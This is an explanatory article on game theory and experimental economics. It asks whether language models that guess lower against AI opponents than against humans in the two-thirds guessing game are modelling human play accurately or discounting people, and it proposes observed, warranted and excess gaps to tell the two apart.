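# When an AI plays differently against people: accurate modelling of human play or biased discounting of humans

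## The question and the game theory it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play simple games of strategy from a written description of the rules. Their choices often change with the kind of opponent described. The clearest case is the guessing game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Kim (2025) tested 28 models on this game in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, and 21 of them guessed markedly lower against other AI models than against humans. The typical guess in that group was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs.

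The gap may exist because the models are right about people. People rarely guess 0, so a player who wants to beat them has to guess higher, and 20 may be close to the best guess. Or the word "human" may lower the models' estimate of the opponent more than the evidence about human play justifies. A guess of 20 is consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what a good player would guess against those particular people, which takes a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

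### Best responses, dominant strategies and equilibrium

A payoff is what a player gets at the end of a game, in money, points or prizes. A belief here is a set of probabilities that a player assigns to the opponents' possible actions. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. The best response to a belief is the action with the highest expected payoff.

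Suppose a player chooses between A and B while an opponent chooses between C and D. A pays 10 against C and nothing against D, and B pays 4 in both cases. A player who puts the chance of C at 0.5 expects 5 from A and 4 from B, so A is the best response. A player who puts it at 0.3 expects only 3 from A, so B is better. The two options are worth the same when the chance is 0.4. Two players who calculate equally well and value money equally can therefore choose differently only because they expect different things of the opponent.

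If B's payoff against C rises to 12, B beats A whatever the opponent does. This makes B a dominant strategy, an action that does at least as well as any other against every possible choice by the opponents. Beliefs about what the opponent will do no longer affect which action is best, so a player who still switches between A and B depending on the opponent must have some other reason.

A best response can rest on a false belief about what the other players will do. Nash equilibrium rules that out. It is a set of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of how people reason in games, describes it as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which players choose rationally and their beliefs about one another are correct. People tend to reach equilibrium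 through experience with similar games. In a game they meet for the first time, they have to reach it by reasoning alone, and in many games the reasoning is too complex for that to be plausible.

### Why the guessing game leads to 0, and why 0 loses

Economists also call the guessing game the beauty contest, after a passage by John Maynard Keynes. In 1936 Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference wins. A sensible competitor ignores personal taste and picks the faces that others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. The version with numbers appeared in a 1986 book by Hervé Moulin, and *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) turned it into a laboratory experiment. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for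 AI models, uses records of people playing the game on the online platform MobLab.

In Nagel's game, all players choose a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. Whoever is closest to p times the average wins a fixed prize, and everyone knows p in advance. Players who tie split the prize, and the rest get nothing. Keynes's competition amounts to p = 1, which can't be used to measure how many steps of reasoning players take, because a player who starts by expecting an average of 50 will answer 50 after one step or ten. If p is 2/3, each further step from that starting point lowers the player's answer.

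Whatever the other players do, the average cannot exceed 100, so the winning value cannot exceed 66.7. A guess of 66.7 therefore weakly dominates every higher guess, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better, and a rational player rules out everything above it. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects them to do the same, so the winning value can be at most 44.4. If the player also believes that the others share this belief, the maximum falls to 29.6. After n rounds of elimination the maximum is 100 × (2/3)^n, which is 13.2 after five rounds and 1.7 after ten, and 0 is the only guess that is never eliminated.

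That is also the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose there were another, with some positive guesses in it, and consider the player who names the highest number. Two thirds of the average lies below that number, so this player would have a better chance by going lower, and the supposed equilibrium was not one. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, everybody choosing 1 is an equilibrium too.)

Every round of the elimination rests on a belief about other people's beliefs, so 0 is the wrong guess if the other players stop reasoning early. If nine opponents guess 36 on average, a tenth player who guesses 0 lowers the overall average to 32.4, which makes the winning value 21.6. Anyone who guesses between 0 and 43.2 is closer to that value, so the player at 0 beats only opponents who guess above 43.2. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, nobody guessed 0 in the first round, and the best first guess would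 have been about 25. Guessing 0 isn't always right against machines either, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models Kim tested, typically guessed 50 whoever its opponents were.

A player's own guess counts towards the average, so the guess that exactly hits the target is slightly less than two thirds of the others' average. Against fourteen opponents who average 50, it is 32.6 rather than 33.3. The difference shrinks as the group grows, and the models below omit this correction.

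With only two players, guessing 0 is a dominant strategy. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower number, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never lose. Guessing 20 against one human is therefore a mistake, however badly that human reasons, although the same guess may be excellent against many humans.

### The level-k model

If people neither guess at random nor follow the chain of reasoning to its end, a theory of their play needs to account for where they stop, as the level-k model does. In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) sorted the players of small matrix games into types, partly by what each type believes about the other players. Nagel's (1995) analysis of the guessing game follows the same idea.

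A level-0 player does not reason about others at all. In most applications level 0 picks at random, which in the guessing game means an average of 50. A level-1 player takes everybody else to be at level 0 and best-responds to that, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on upwards. Each step multiplies the previous guess by p, so that

guess at level k = 50 × p^k

For p = 2/3, this gives 50 at level 0, 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. Crawford and colleagues stress that nobody has to play at level 0. Level 0 may exist only as the level-1 player's idea of other people.

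These guesses are half the ceilings that the elimination argument produces, because the chain starts from 50 instead of 100. Elimination only sets an upper limit, so a player who has gone through two rounds of it may still guess anything up to 44.4. The level-k model assigns one number to each level, so researchers can look for clusters of guesses at those numbers and reject the model if the clusters are missing.

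We can also infer a player's belief from their guess, if we assume that the guess is a best response to some belief and not, for instance, a familiar answer the player has copied. A player who best-responds with 20 must expect the others to average about 30, and one who best-responds with 0 must expect an average of 0. The number in the series closest to 20 is the level-2 guess of 22.2, which is the best response to a crowd that answers 33.3.

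### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-2 player, as just defined, is oddly certain about the world: everyone else is at level 1, with nobody lower and nobody higher. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this certainty with a mixture. In their model each player best-responds to a blend of all the lower levels, in the proportions in which those levels really occur. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

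f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average level in the population. The reason for this shape is that every further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer people take it. A level-k player gets the relative shares of the lower levels right but leaves out everyone at their own level or above. The weight that such a player gives to some lower level h is therefore

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

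Camerer and colleagues propose τ = 1.5 as a reasonable value for many games. With this value, the formula puts 22.3 percent of players at level 0 and 33.5 percent at level 1. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else belongs to one of these two groups, and scaling their shares up to a total of 1 gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses two thirds of that, 26.7. Repeating the calculation for higher levels gives the last column below.

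| Level | Share of players when τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the level-k model, guesses approach 0 as the level rises. In the cognitive hierarchy model, they level off just above 22, because a high-level player has an almost correct picture of the population, whose average guess is about 33.5. A guess of about 22 alone doesn't show whether a player stopped after two steps, as a level-2 player does in the level-k model, or could have continued reasoning indefinitely but chose 22 because they knew how the others would guess.

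In both models, every player above level 0 also assumes that they think further than everybody else. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill in many fields. In the example, the level-2 player overlooks the 44 percent of the population at level 2 or higher, and so expects an average of 40 when the true average is 33.5.

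Researchers now also fit these models to the play of machines. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated both for six language models of the GPT-4o generation in fifteen small matrix games. In the simplest version of the test, the average levels were between about 0.4 and 1.25. They estimated levels instead of counting winnings because winnings can mislead. In one of their examples, a player who perfectly predicts a naive opponent and best-responds earns 0.5 on average, while the opponent earns 3.

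### Quantal response

The models so far assume that every player above level 0 always finds the best response. Real players make mistakes, and they make them more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought this idea into game theory from statistical models of choice. Those models go back to psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter and found more errors when the difference was small.

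In a quantal response, better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen. For two actions A and B with expected payoffs π_A and π_B, the usual formula is

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(π_A − π_B)))

The parameter λ (lambda) measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses each option with equal probability, and as λ grows the choice approaches a strict best response. In the earlier game with payoffs of 10, 0 and 4, a player who thinks the chance of C is one half expects 5 from A and 4 from B. With λ = 2 that player chooses A 88 percent of the time, and with λ = 0.2 only 55 percent. If the chance of C rises to 0.9, A's expected payoff rises to 9, so its advantage over B grows from 1 to 5, and the player with λ = 0.2 chooses A 73 percent of the time.

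In a quantal response equilibrium, all players respond in this noisy way and their beliefs match the noisy choices that the others make. Camerer and colleagues point out that their cognitive hierarchy model instead keeps exact best responses and drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. Some economists have objected that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the errors may take any form. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) accept this in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, but answer that the theory makes falsifiable predictions under the standard assumption that the errors for different actions are independent and follow the same distribution.

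In the guessing game, errors away from the equilibrium can only raise the average, because the equilibrium guess of 0 is the lowest allowed. If nine players in ten guess 0 and the tenth names a number at random, the average is around 5 and the winning value a little over 3. A player can therefore have good reason to guess above 0 even when nearly all the others understand the game perfectly, as long as a few of them are careless.

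A single model can also include both depth and noise, as *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) does for more than 90,000 human choices in two-player games. The fuller versions of its model separate the player's own precision from the precision the player expects of the opponent. Only the second is a belief about someone else, and a player who makes no slips can still badly misjudge the opponent's precision.

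## How people play, against each other and against machines

Whether 20 is a good guess against humans depends on what they guess. Economists have collected people's guesses since the early 1990s, mostly from students, but also from conference audiences and newspaper readers. The average guess differs a good deal between groups.

### First guesses in the laboratory

Nagel seated 15 to 18 students at a time far apart in a large classroom and offered 20 German marks (about $13 at the time) to the winner of each round. In the first round, the 67 students who played with p = 2/3 guessed 36.73 on average, and the 48 who played with p = 1/2 guessed 27.05. Two thirds of the first average is 24.5 and half of the second is 13.5, so both groups guessed, on average, more than ten points above their target.

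A minority of very high guesses pulled up the mean. In the p = 1/2 game the median guess was 17, ten points below the mean. In the two-thirds game one student in ten guessed above 67, although 66.7 always does at least as well. Nearly half of the guesses in each game were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The best guess in the two-thirds game was about 25, which is within the band that Nagel assigned to level 2. About a quarter of the students guessed within that band, and they did about as well as anyone could have against that group, whatever they knew about the equilibrium.

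Average guesses vary between groups of this size, even when the groups come from the same university and play by the same rules. The first-round averages of the four two-thirds sessions ranged from 32.9 to 39.7, which puts the best guess between 22 and 26. A gap of three or four points between an AI model's guess and the best guess against one classroom is therefore weak evidence of how well the model understands people.

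### Students and experts, with two players and with eighteen

A 2008 experiment by Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel compared first-year students with people attending academic conferences, and games of two players with games of eighteen. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), who put the same games to language models in *Strategizing with AI*, give the average human guesses:

| Players | Two-player game | Eighteen-player game |
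|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 35.57 | 29.31 |
| Conference audiences | 21.73 | 18.98 |

In the two-player game, a player who chooses 0 can never lose, yet only 10 percent of the students chose 0. Among the conference audiences, who worked on economics or the psychology of decisions, 37 percent chose it. Both groups also guessed higher with two players than with eighteen, although the difference was not statistically significant for the conference audiences.

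In a large group, a guess above 0 may come from someone who has found the equilibrium and doubts that the others have, or from someone who never found it. The two-player game separates these cases because 0 is dominant there. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) tested it on first-year students in Barcelona who had no training in game theory. Of the 132 who played it before anything else, 13 chose 0 in the first round and 28 chose a number above 50. The stakes were low (early sessions paid 100 pesetas a round, roughly the price of a coffee), so some students may not have thought very hard.

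The same pairs then played nine more rounds. By the tenth round, 25 of the 34 students who saw their partner's number after each round were choosing 0, compared with 12 of the 46 who learned only whether they had won and 13 of the 52 who learned nothing. Seeing the other player's choices therefore improved play much more than thinking about the same problem ten times.

In one version of the experiment, students played the large-group game first and then the two-player game. They guessed higher in the two-player game, which makes no sense for anyone who understands why 0 cannot lose there. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that positive guesses in large groups come mainly from people's own limited reasoning, and much less from doubts about the other players. Students who had first learned to play 0 in pairs, with full feedback, guessed higher in the large group, which is what a player should do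 if they understand the game and expect that others don't. So people can reason this way, but few of these students did so unprompted.

### Newspaper readers

In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German edition of *Scientific American* (*Spektrum der Wissenschaft*) each ran the two-thirds game as a competition for readers. The economist Richard Thaler organised the one in the *Financial Times*. Readers had one or two weeks to think and could win two transatlantic flights or several hundred dollars. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed the 7,900 entries together.

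The readers guessed lower than the students in Bonn. The average guess was 25.47 in *Expansión*, 22.08 in *Spektrum* and 18.91 in the *Financial Times*, and the winning numbers were 16.99, 14.7 and 13, respectively. In all three contests the guesses clustered near 33 and 22, as in the laboratory, but also at the equilibrium (in *Expansión* this was 1, the lowest number allowed). About 13 percent of readers chose the equilibrium, which almost no student does in a first round.

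More time explains part of the difference. When undergraduates in Barcelona took the problem home for a week, about 7 percent gave the equilibrium answer, compared with none in the Bonn classroom. Training explains more. Among game theorists and their students, the share was between 20 and 40 percent. The wording of the rules may also have mattered. The *Financial Times* explained the game with an example in which 20 was the winning number, and its readers sent in far fewer numbers above 50 than readers of the other two publications. Once Nagel and colleagues removed all guesses above 50, they could not distinguish the British readers' guesses from the German readers' guesses.

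Some entries weren't attempts to guess well. One *Expansión* reader started a chain letter asking friends to send in 100, to raise the average and win with a higher number than anyone else would expect. A player who assumes that all opponents are trying to win, however deeply they reason, doesn't account for such people.

Nagel and colleagues randomly selected 50 *Spektrum* readers who had explained the equilibrium in comments sent with their entries. Of these, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers because they expected others not to get that far, but most still guessed too low. The average guess of the 50 was 6, and four in five guessed below 10, while the winning number was 14.7. Most people who had solved the game thus overestimated their fellow readers. The researchers relate this to what psychologists call false consensus, the assumption that other people think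 as we do.

A second group of *Spektrum* readers did better by gathering data. Twenty-one of them reported trying the game on friends, relatives or school classes before entering. Half of these chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with only 14 percent of all entrants. One reader organised a contest of 150 people in an internet newsgroup, where the winning number was 14.81. That reader then submitted 14.2 to *Spektrum*, half a point from the number that won among 2,728 entries.

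### How well the models fit

With an average level τ of 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts an average guess of about 33.5 in the two-thirds game. This is between the averages for the Bonn students (36.73) and the other first-year students (29.31), so it is a decent forecast for a group of undergraduates.

The model does less well elsewhere. Solving its formula for the τ that would produce each observed average gives about 1.1 for the Bonn students, 2.7 for the readers of *Expansión* and 4 for those of the *Financial Times*. A τ of 4 implies that most *Financial Times* readers took three, four or five steps. At that value the model's guesses level off near 13 and never come close to 0, whereas the real guesses had a peak at 0 and 1. Nagel and colleagues found no comment from a reader who had stopped at exactly four steps. People who got beyond the second or third step went all the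 way to the equilibrium, though some then chose a higher number. The low average guess therefore comes from mixing ordinary guessers with a minority who solved the game, and a Poisson distribution of levels describes that mixture badly.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, recorded each person's first responses to 16 different guessing games, because several lines of thought can lead to the same number in a single game. The two players in a pair can have different target fractions, and payoffs fall gradually with distance from the target. Reaching the equilibrium takes between 3 and 52 rounds of elimination, depending on the game. A level-1 player and a level-2 player would produce different series of 16 guesses, and either series would be hard to produce by accident.

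The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein (2012) designed another game to make the steps easy to see. Two players each request and receive an amount of money between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus. Asking for 20 guarantees the most money and requires no thought about the opponent. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19 to get the bonus, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each further step gives up one unit for certain, so it pays only if the player believes the opponent stopped one step earlier.

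If people had a fixed level, researchers could measure it in one game and use it to predict play in the next. There is some evidence that something stable contributes to a person's level. In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024), 141 students played a three-person guessing game with p = 0.7 for at least five rounds. They then took a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns and a test of judgment, which asked for the best course of action in difficult situations at work. Students who scored higher on either test tended to play at higher levels, but the effect of judgment was about half as large, and much of it came from the reasoning ability that both tests measure.

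Students who scored high on abstract reasoning chose 0 more often, while students with good judgment chose it less often. As a group's average fell over the rounds, those with good judgment were slower to jump to 0, which is often unprofitable while the other players are still lowering their numbers. So someone who picks 0 has not necessarily understood the other players better than someone who picks 10.

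People's levels of strategic reasoning do not carry over reliably between kinds of games. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Georganas, Healy and Weber, who tested people on two families of games and found that strategic sophistication varied between the two. An average level estimated from guessing games is therefore a weak basis for predicting how people will bargain or bid, or for deciding what an AI model should predict.

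Researchers have begun to use language models to predict human play in games for which no data exist. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, gave copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning. They chose the mixture of instructions that best reproduced Arad and Rubinstein's results, which come from fewer than 200 people. They tested this mixture on 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new games they had built, with 4,500 people playing one game each. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without such instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did.

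The margin over equilibrium was the smallest of the three, perhaps because many of the new games had a dominant strategy, and equilibrium play in such games doesn't depend on guessing anyone's beliefs. The margin over plain GPT-4o matters more here. A language model has learned from a great deal of writing about human behaviour, and it evidently uses some of that knowledge only when prompted in the right form. So when a language model predicts human play poorly, that is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge to predict better.

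In a smaller test, Manning and Horton had new participants from an online panel play four games closely related to the original. The tuned mixture predicted some of the results better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did, so data from one group of people can be a mediocre guide to how another group plays a slightly different game.

### Guessing against language models

All the guesses so far came from people who knew they were playing other people. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested how people play against machines. In April 2024, 72 university students played a three-player version of the two-thirds game for a prize of £3. First they played it against two other students from the same session, as one of six guessing games in random order. Later they played it against ChatGPT and Claude. Because the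 same people made both choices, the comparison does not depend on two groups being alike. Nobody learned any results until the end.

The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. Half of the participants guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 percent guessed higher, by 7 points. Much of the difference comes from people choosing 0, who rose from 4 percent (3 people) against students to 15 percent (11 people) against the models. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, and the difference was only marginally significant.

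Some of the drop may come from the order of the games. Every participant faced the language models last, after several rounds of thinking about the same kind of problem, and people who keep thinking about this game may lower their guesses even without feedback. Barak and Costa-Gomes checked for this by leaving out the one session that began with the matching game against students. The difference between the averages then fell to 4.1 points and was no longer significant. The share of zeros still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but with 54 people left, this increase was only marginally significant. Putting the machines first for half of the participants would have shown whether the order mattered.

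Of the 11 people who chose 0 against the machines, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0 or to know this kind of task already. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would choose 0 and share the prize. The last expected the two models to cooperate at least with each other. Cooperation is an odd reason to choose 0, since the players would split the prize equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was, and each would get only a third of what a sole winner gets.

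Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to participants with high strategic ability. Twelve students met the criteria, which were to choose 0 in at least one of two two-player games, win a game in which they knew their opponents' numbers, and make a choice that fitted their own prediction of what others would do. The evidence that these students drove the shift is weaker than the rest, because the comparison in the results covers 17 people instead of 12 and is only marginally significant (36 percent zeros against 10 percent among the others). Most participants were not held back by the calculation, since 59 of the 72 found a winning guess when shown the numbers of eight opponents.

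The students were wrong about these particular machines. The researchers had put the game to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both had answered 50. Against two opponents who guess 50, the guess that hits the target exactly is 28.6, because two thirds of the average of 50, 50 and 28.6 is 28.6. Against two students who guess 29, it is 16.6. A well-informed player would have guessed about 12 points higher against the machines than against the students, but the students guessed 6 points lower. The mistake did not stop them from beating the machines, since any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50.

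The students' belief was understandable. They knew the names of two famous AI systems but had no record of how either played, and more recent models do guess much lower. But their example shows that people, too, adjust their play to an opponent's name, and can do so in the wrong direction.

### Cooperating with GPT-5.2

In the guessing game, a player gains nothing by being kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players can help or exploit each other, so people may treat a machine differently from a person even if they expect both to behave the same way. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a version in which each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting is a dominant strategy in a single round, but each match had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every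 round. Matches therefore lasted five rounds on average, and a player could respond to a defection in the next round.

A player's best choice therefore depends on what they believe about their partner. Two players who always cooperate can expect 150 points each over a match. A player who defects from the start against someone who retaliates earns 37 points once and then 17 a round, about 105 in all. Against a partner who always defects, a player can expect 85 points by always defecting and 68 by cooperating once and then defecting. With these payoffs, it is better to start by cooperating if the chance that the partner will return it is above roughly 27 percent.

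Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven such matches each, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and told everyone whether their partner was an AI or a person. One group played the AI without chat, a second could chat with it once before each match, and a third could chat with it before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another participant. People who played the AI without chat cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. A single chat before each match raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment with human pairs, repeated chat had added more than this one percentage point.

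People who played in silence did badly against GPT-5.2, even though it was an easy partner to do well with. It opened with cooperation in at least 98 percent of those matches and then mostly copied its partner's previous move. Yet constant defection was the strategy that best fit about 40 percent of the human players. When cooperation broke down in this group, the human had defected first in 99.6 percent of cases. Experience helped somewhat, as mutual cooperation rose from 34 percent of rounds in the first three matches to 52 percent in the last three.

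No group of people played other people in silence, so this result can't be attributed to distrust of machines. Anwar and Georgalos cite several earlier experiments in which people cooperated less once they knew that they faced an AI. In one of these, by Karpus and colleagues (2021), participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The difference in their own play must therefore have come from how much they cared about the partner.

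When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance and was no longer clear in the last three matches. Both sides cooperated in 83 percent of rounds with the AI and 69 percent of rounds between two people, but this larger gap also reflects how steadily the AI, GPT-5.2, cooperated. The two groups also played in different cities, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with each other, because the AI took time to reply.

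People also seem to have cooperated differently with the AI. An estimated 40 percent of those with a human partner played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, compared with none of those with an AI partner. The estimated share who cooperated unconditionally was 15 percent with humans and 40 percent with the AI. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies differ only after a defection, and only 16 percent of rounds with the AI followed one. People kept nearly all of their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish, so a partner who believed every message would have expected more retaliation than occurred.

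### Which humans?

Average guesses in the two-thirds game vary widely between groups. The last column of the table gives two thirds of each group's average, which is close to the best guess against that group when many people play.

| Group | Source | Average guess | Two thirds of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn students, first round | Nagel | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| First-year students, 18 players | Alekseenko and colleagues | 29.3 | 19.5 |
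| Readers of *Expansión* | Nagel and colleagues | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Readers of *Spektrum* | Nagel and colleagues | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| Conference audiences, 18 players | Alekseenko and colleagues | 19.0 | 12.7 |
| Readers of the *Financial Times* | Nagel and colleagues | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Bonn students, fourth round, by session | Nagel | 3.2 to 16.7 | 2.1 to 11.1 |

The first and last rows describe the same people, less than an hour apart. After each round they saw all the numbers, and most chose a lower one in the next. They do not seem to have reasoned more deeply as they went on. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, and that average kept falling. Mood also has an effect. Alekseenko and colleagues cite experiments in which people under stress guessed higher and angry people reasoned less far, while sadness made little difference.

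The best guess therefore depends on which humans are playing. It is 25 against some groups and 2 against others, and a prompt that says only that the opponents are human does not specify which group a language model faces. Kim found that models told they were playing humans typically guessed 20. That would have been several points too low for the Bonn classroom, almost exactly right for the first-year students and too high for the readers of the *Financial Times*. A researcher who compared this guess with the first group could report that the models overestimate people, while one who compared it with the last could report that they underestimate them.

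The description should also include what the humans believe about their opponents. Nearly all the data on human guesses come from people who thought they were playing other people. If the humans know that an AI model is playing too, some may lower their guesses, as the students did against ChatGPT and Claude, which would lower the best guess for the model.

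## What counts as calibrated and what counts as bias

Once a researcher specifies which people and which machines a model is facing, there is a best guess against each, and the model's guesses can be right or wrong. Calibrated play requires a belief that is close to how the opponents really choose and an action that is a best response to that belief.

A belief is calibrated when its probabilities match real frequencies. If a player thinks 30 percent of opponents will guess below 20, then about 30 percent of them should. In a Nash equilibrium, every player has calibrated beliefs and plays a best response to them. Calibrated play requires this of only one player, so the opponents may play badly.

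A player's belief about the others and their response to that belief can each be wrong while the other is right. Suppose a player faces 17 of Nagel's students, whose average guess was 36.73. If the player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, the reasoning is good but the belief is wrong. If the player expects 37 and also guesses 37, the belief is right but the player forgot to take two thirds of that average. In the two-player game, the response can be wrong whatever the player believes, as it was for most of Grosskopf and Nagel's students.

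*BehaviorBench* tests the two abilities separately. Some tasks ask a model to predict or imitate a particular person's behaviour. In its version of the guessing game, the model instead picks its own number and tries to win against recorded human players.

### The target number

Suppose that n people play, that the other n − 1 players guess m on average, and that the last player guesses x. The average of all the guesses is then [(n − 1)m + x] / n. The last player hits the winning value exactly if x is p times that average:

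x = p × [(n − 1)m + x] / n

Multiplying both sides by n and moving the terms with x to one side gives x(n − p) = p(n − 1)m, so

target number = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

For a group of 18 with p = 2/3 and m = 36.73, the target number is 24.0, almost 13 points below the students' average. A player can therefore guess far below the human average and be exactly right about the humans. Harper (2010), in *A Population-Centric Approach to the Beauty Contest Game*, states the general rule that a winner has to reason more steps ahead than the surrounding population, but not too many more.

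The correction for the player's own guess is only half a point here, and Nagel saw no sign that the students tried to calculate it. If the other players' average guess is the same, the target number is 21.0 in a group of three and 18.4 in a group of two. Kim did not give the models the number of players, so even an exact estimate of the average human guess would not have been enough to calculate the target number.

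The target number is not always the best guess, because the usual rules reward the closest guess, however far it is from the target. In *Uncovering seeds*, Ballester, Vorsatz and Ponti (2023) study games in which a player's loss is the square of the distance between their guess and the target. Under that rule, the formula gives the exact best response if m is the average the player expects. When only the closest guess wins, the best response depends on the other players' individual guesses as well as the average. In *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests*, Breitmoser (2012) shows that guessing the expected target is not generally a best response in such games, even with more than two players.

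Suppose that in a large group the winning value is equally likely to be anywhere between 22 and 26, and that the nearest rivals have guessed 23.5 and 24.5. A guess of 24, the middle of the range, wins only if the value is between 23.75 and 24.25, which is one chance in eight. A guess of 23 wins whenever the value is below 23.25, which is almost one chance in three. The best guess is therefore away from the middle, but only by about a point. The rule makes a much bigger difference with two players. Against an opponent who guesses 36, the target number is 18, but every guess below 36 wins.

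### Observed, warranted and excess gaps

Let a_H be the model's choice against humans and a_M its choice against machines. Let b_H and b_M be the best responses to how those humans and those machines really play. Then

observed gap = a_H − a_M

warranted gap = b_H − b_M

excess gap = observed gap − warranted gap = (a_H − b_H) − (a_M − b_M)

In the last expression, the excess gap is the model's error against humans minus its error against machines. The table lists five invented players in groups of 18. The best guess is 24 against the humans and 10 against the machines, so the warranted gap is 14.

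| Player | Guess against humans | Guess against machines | Observed gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 24 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Underrates people | 34 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Overrates machines | 24 | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Overrates both | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Makes no distinction | 20 | 20 | 0 | −14 |

The player who underrates people expects them to average 52, when they average 37. The player who overrates machines is exactly right about people. Both have an excess gap of 10, so you can't tell from the gap alone whether a player underrates people. An excess gap of 0 doesn't mean a player is calibrated either, because the player who overrates both kinds of opponent guesses 10 points too low against each, and the errors cancel. Researchers therefore need to report the two errors separately as well as the difference between them.

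The observed gap is even less informative, because the calibrated player in the table also has one, even though its beliefs about humans are correct. Kim nonetheless interprets the gap as a measure of how much more rational the models believe AIs to be, and concludes that they have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning".

In games with only a few possible actions, choices can hide large errors in belief or exaggerate small ones. In the earlier game, A is the better choice if the opponent plays C more than 40 percent of the time, and B is better otherwise. If humans play C 45 percent of the time and machines 35 percent, the right choices are A against humans and B against machines. A player who thinks humans play C 90 percent of the time still makes both choices correctly. A player who thinks humans play C 39 percent of the time is much closer to the truth but chooses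 wrongly against them.

### Four sources of an excess gap

A player may have a wrong belief about people. If it expects them to reason less well than the evidence suggests, it is discounting them, but it can also overestimate how well they reason.

An AI that plays differently against people may have a wrong belief about machines rather than about humans. "Machines" is as vague a description as "humans". When told they face other AIs, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guesses 50 and GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, typically guesses 0. A player that expects every machine to guess 0 will show a large gap between its play against people and its play against older models, even if it doesn't underrate people.

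A belief can also start out reasonable and then fail to move with the evidence. The standard rule for combining an earlier expectation with new evidence is a weighted average:

new belief = (w₀ × old belief + w₁ × evidence) / (w₀ + w₁)

where the weights w₀ and w₁ reflect how much information is behind each. Suppose that a player expects people to average 36.7 and gives this expectation as much weight as 20 observed guesses. It then sees 60 guesses from the people it is about to play, and these average 20. It should now expect an average of about 24 and guess about 16. If it still guesses 24, it has ignored the evidence. If it does this with humans but learns normally about machines, the result is an excess gap.

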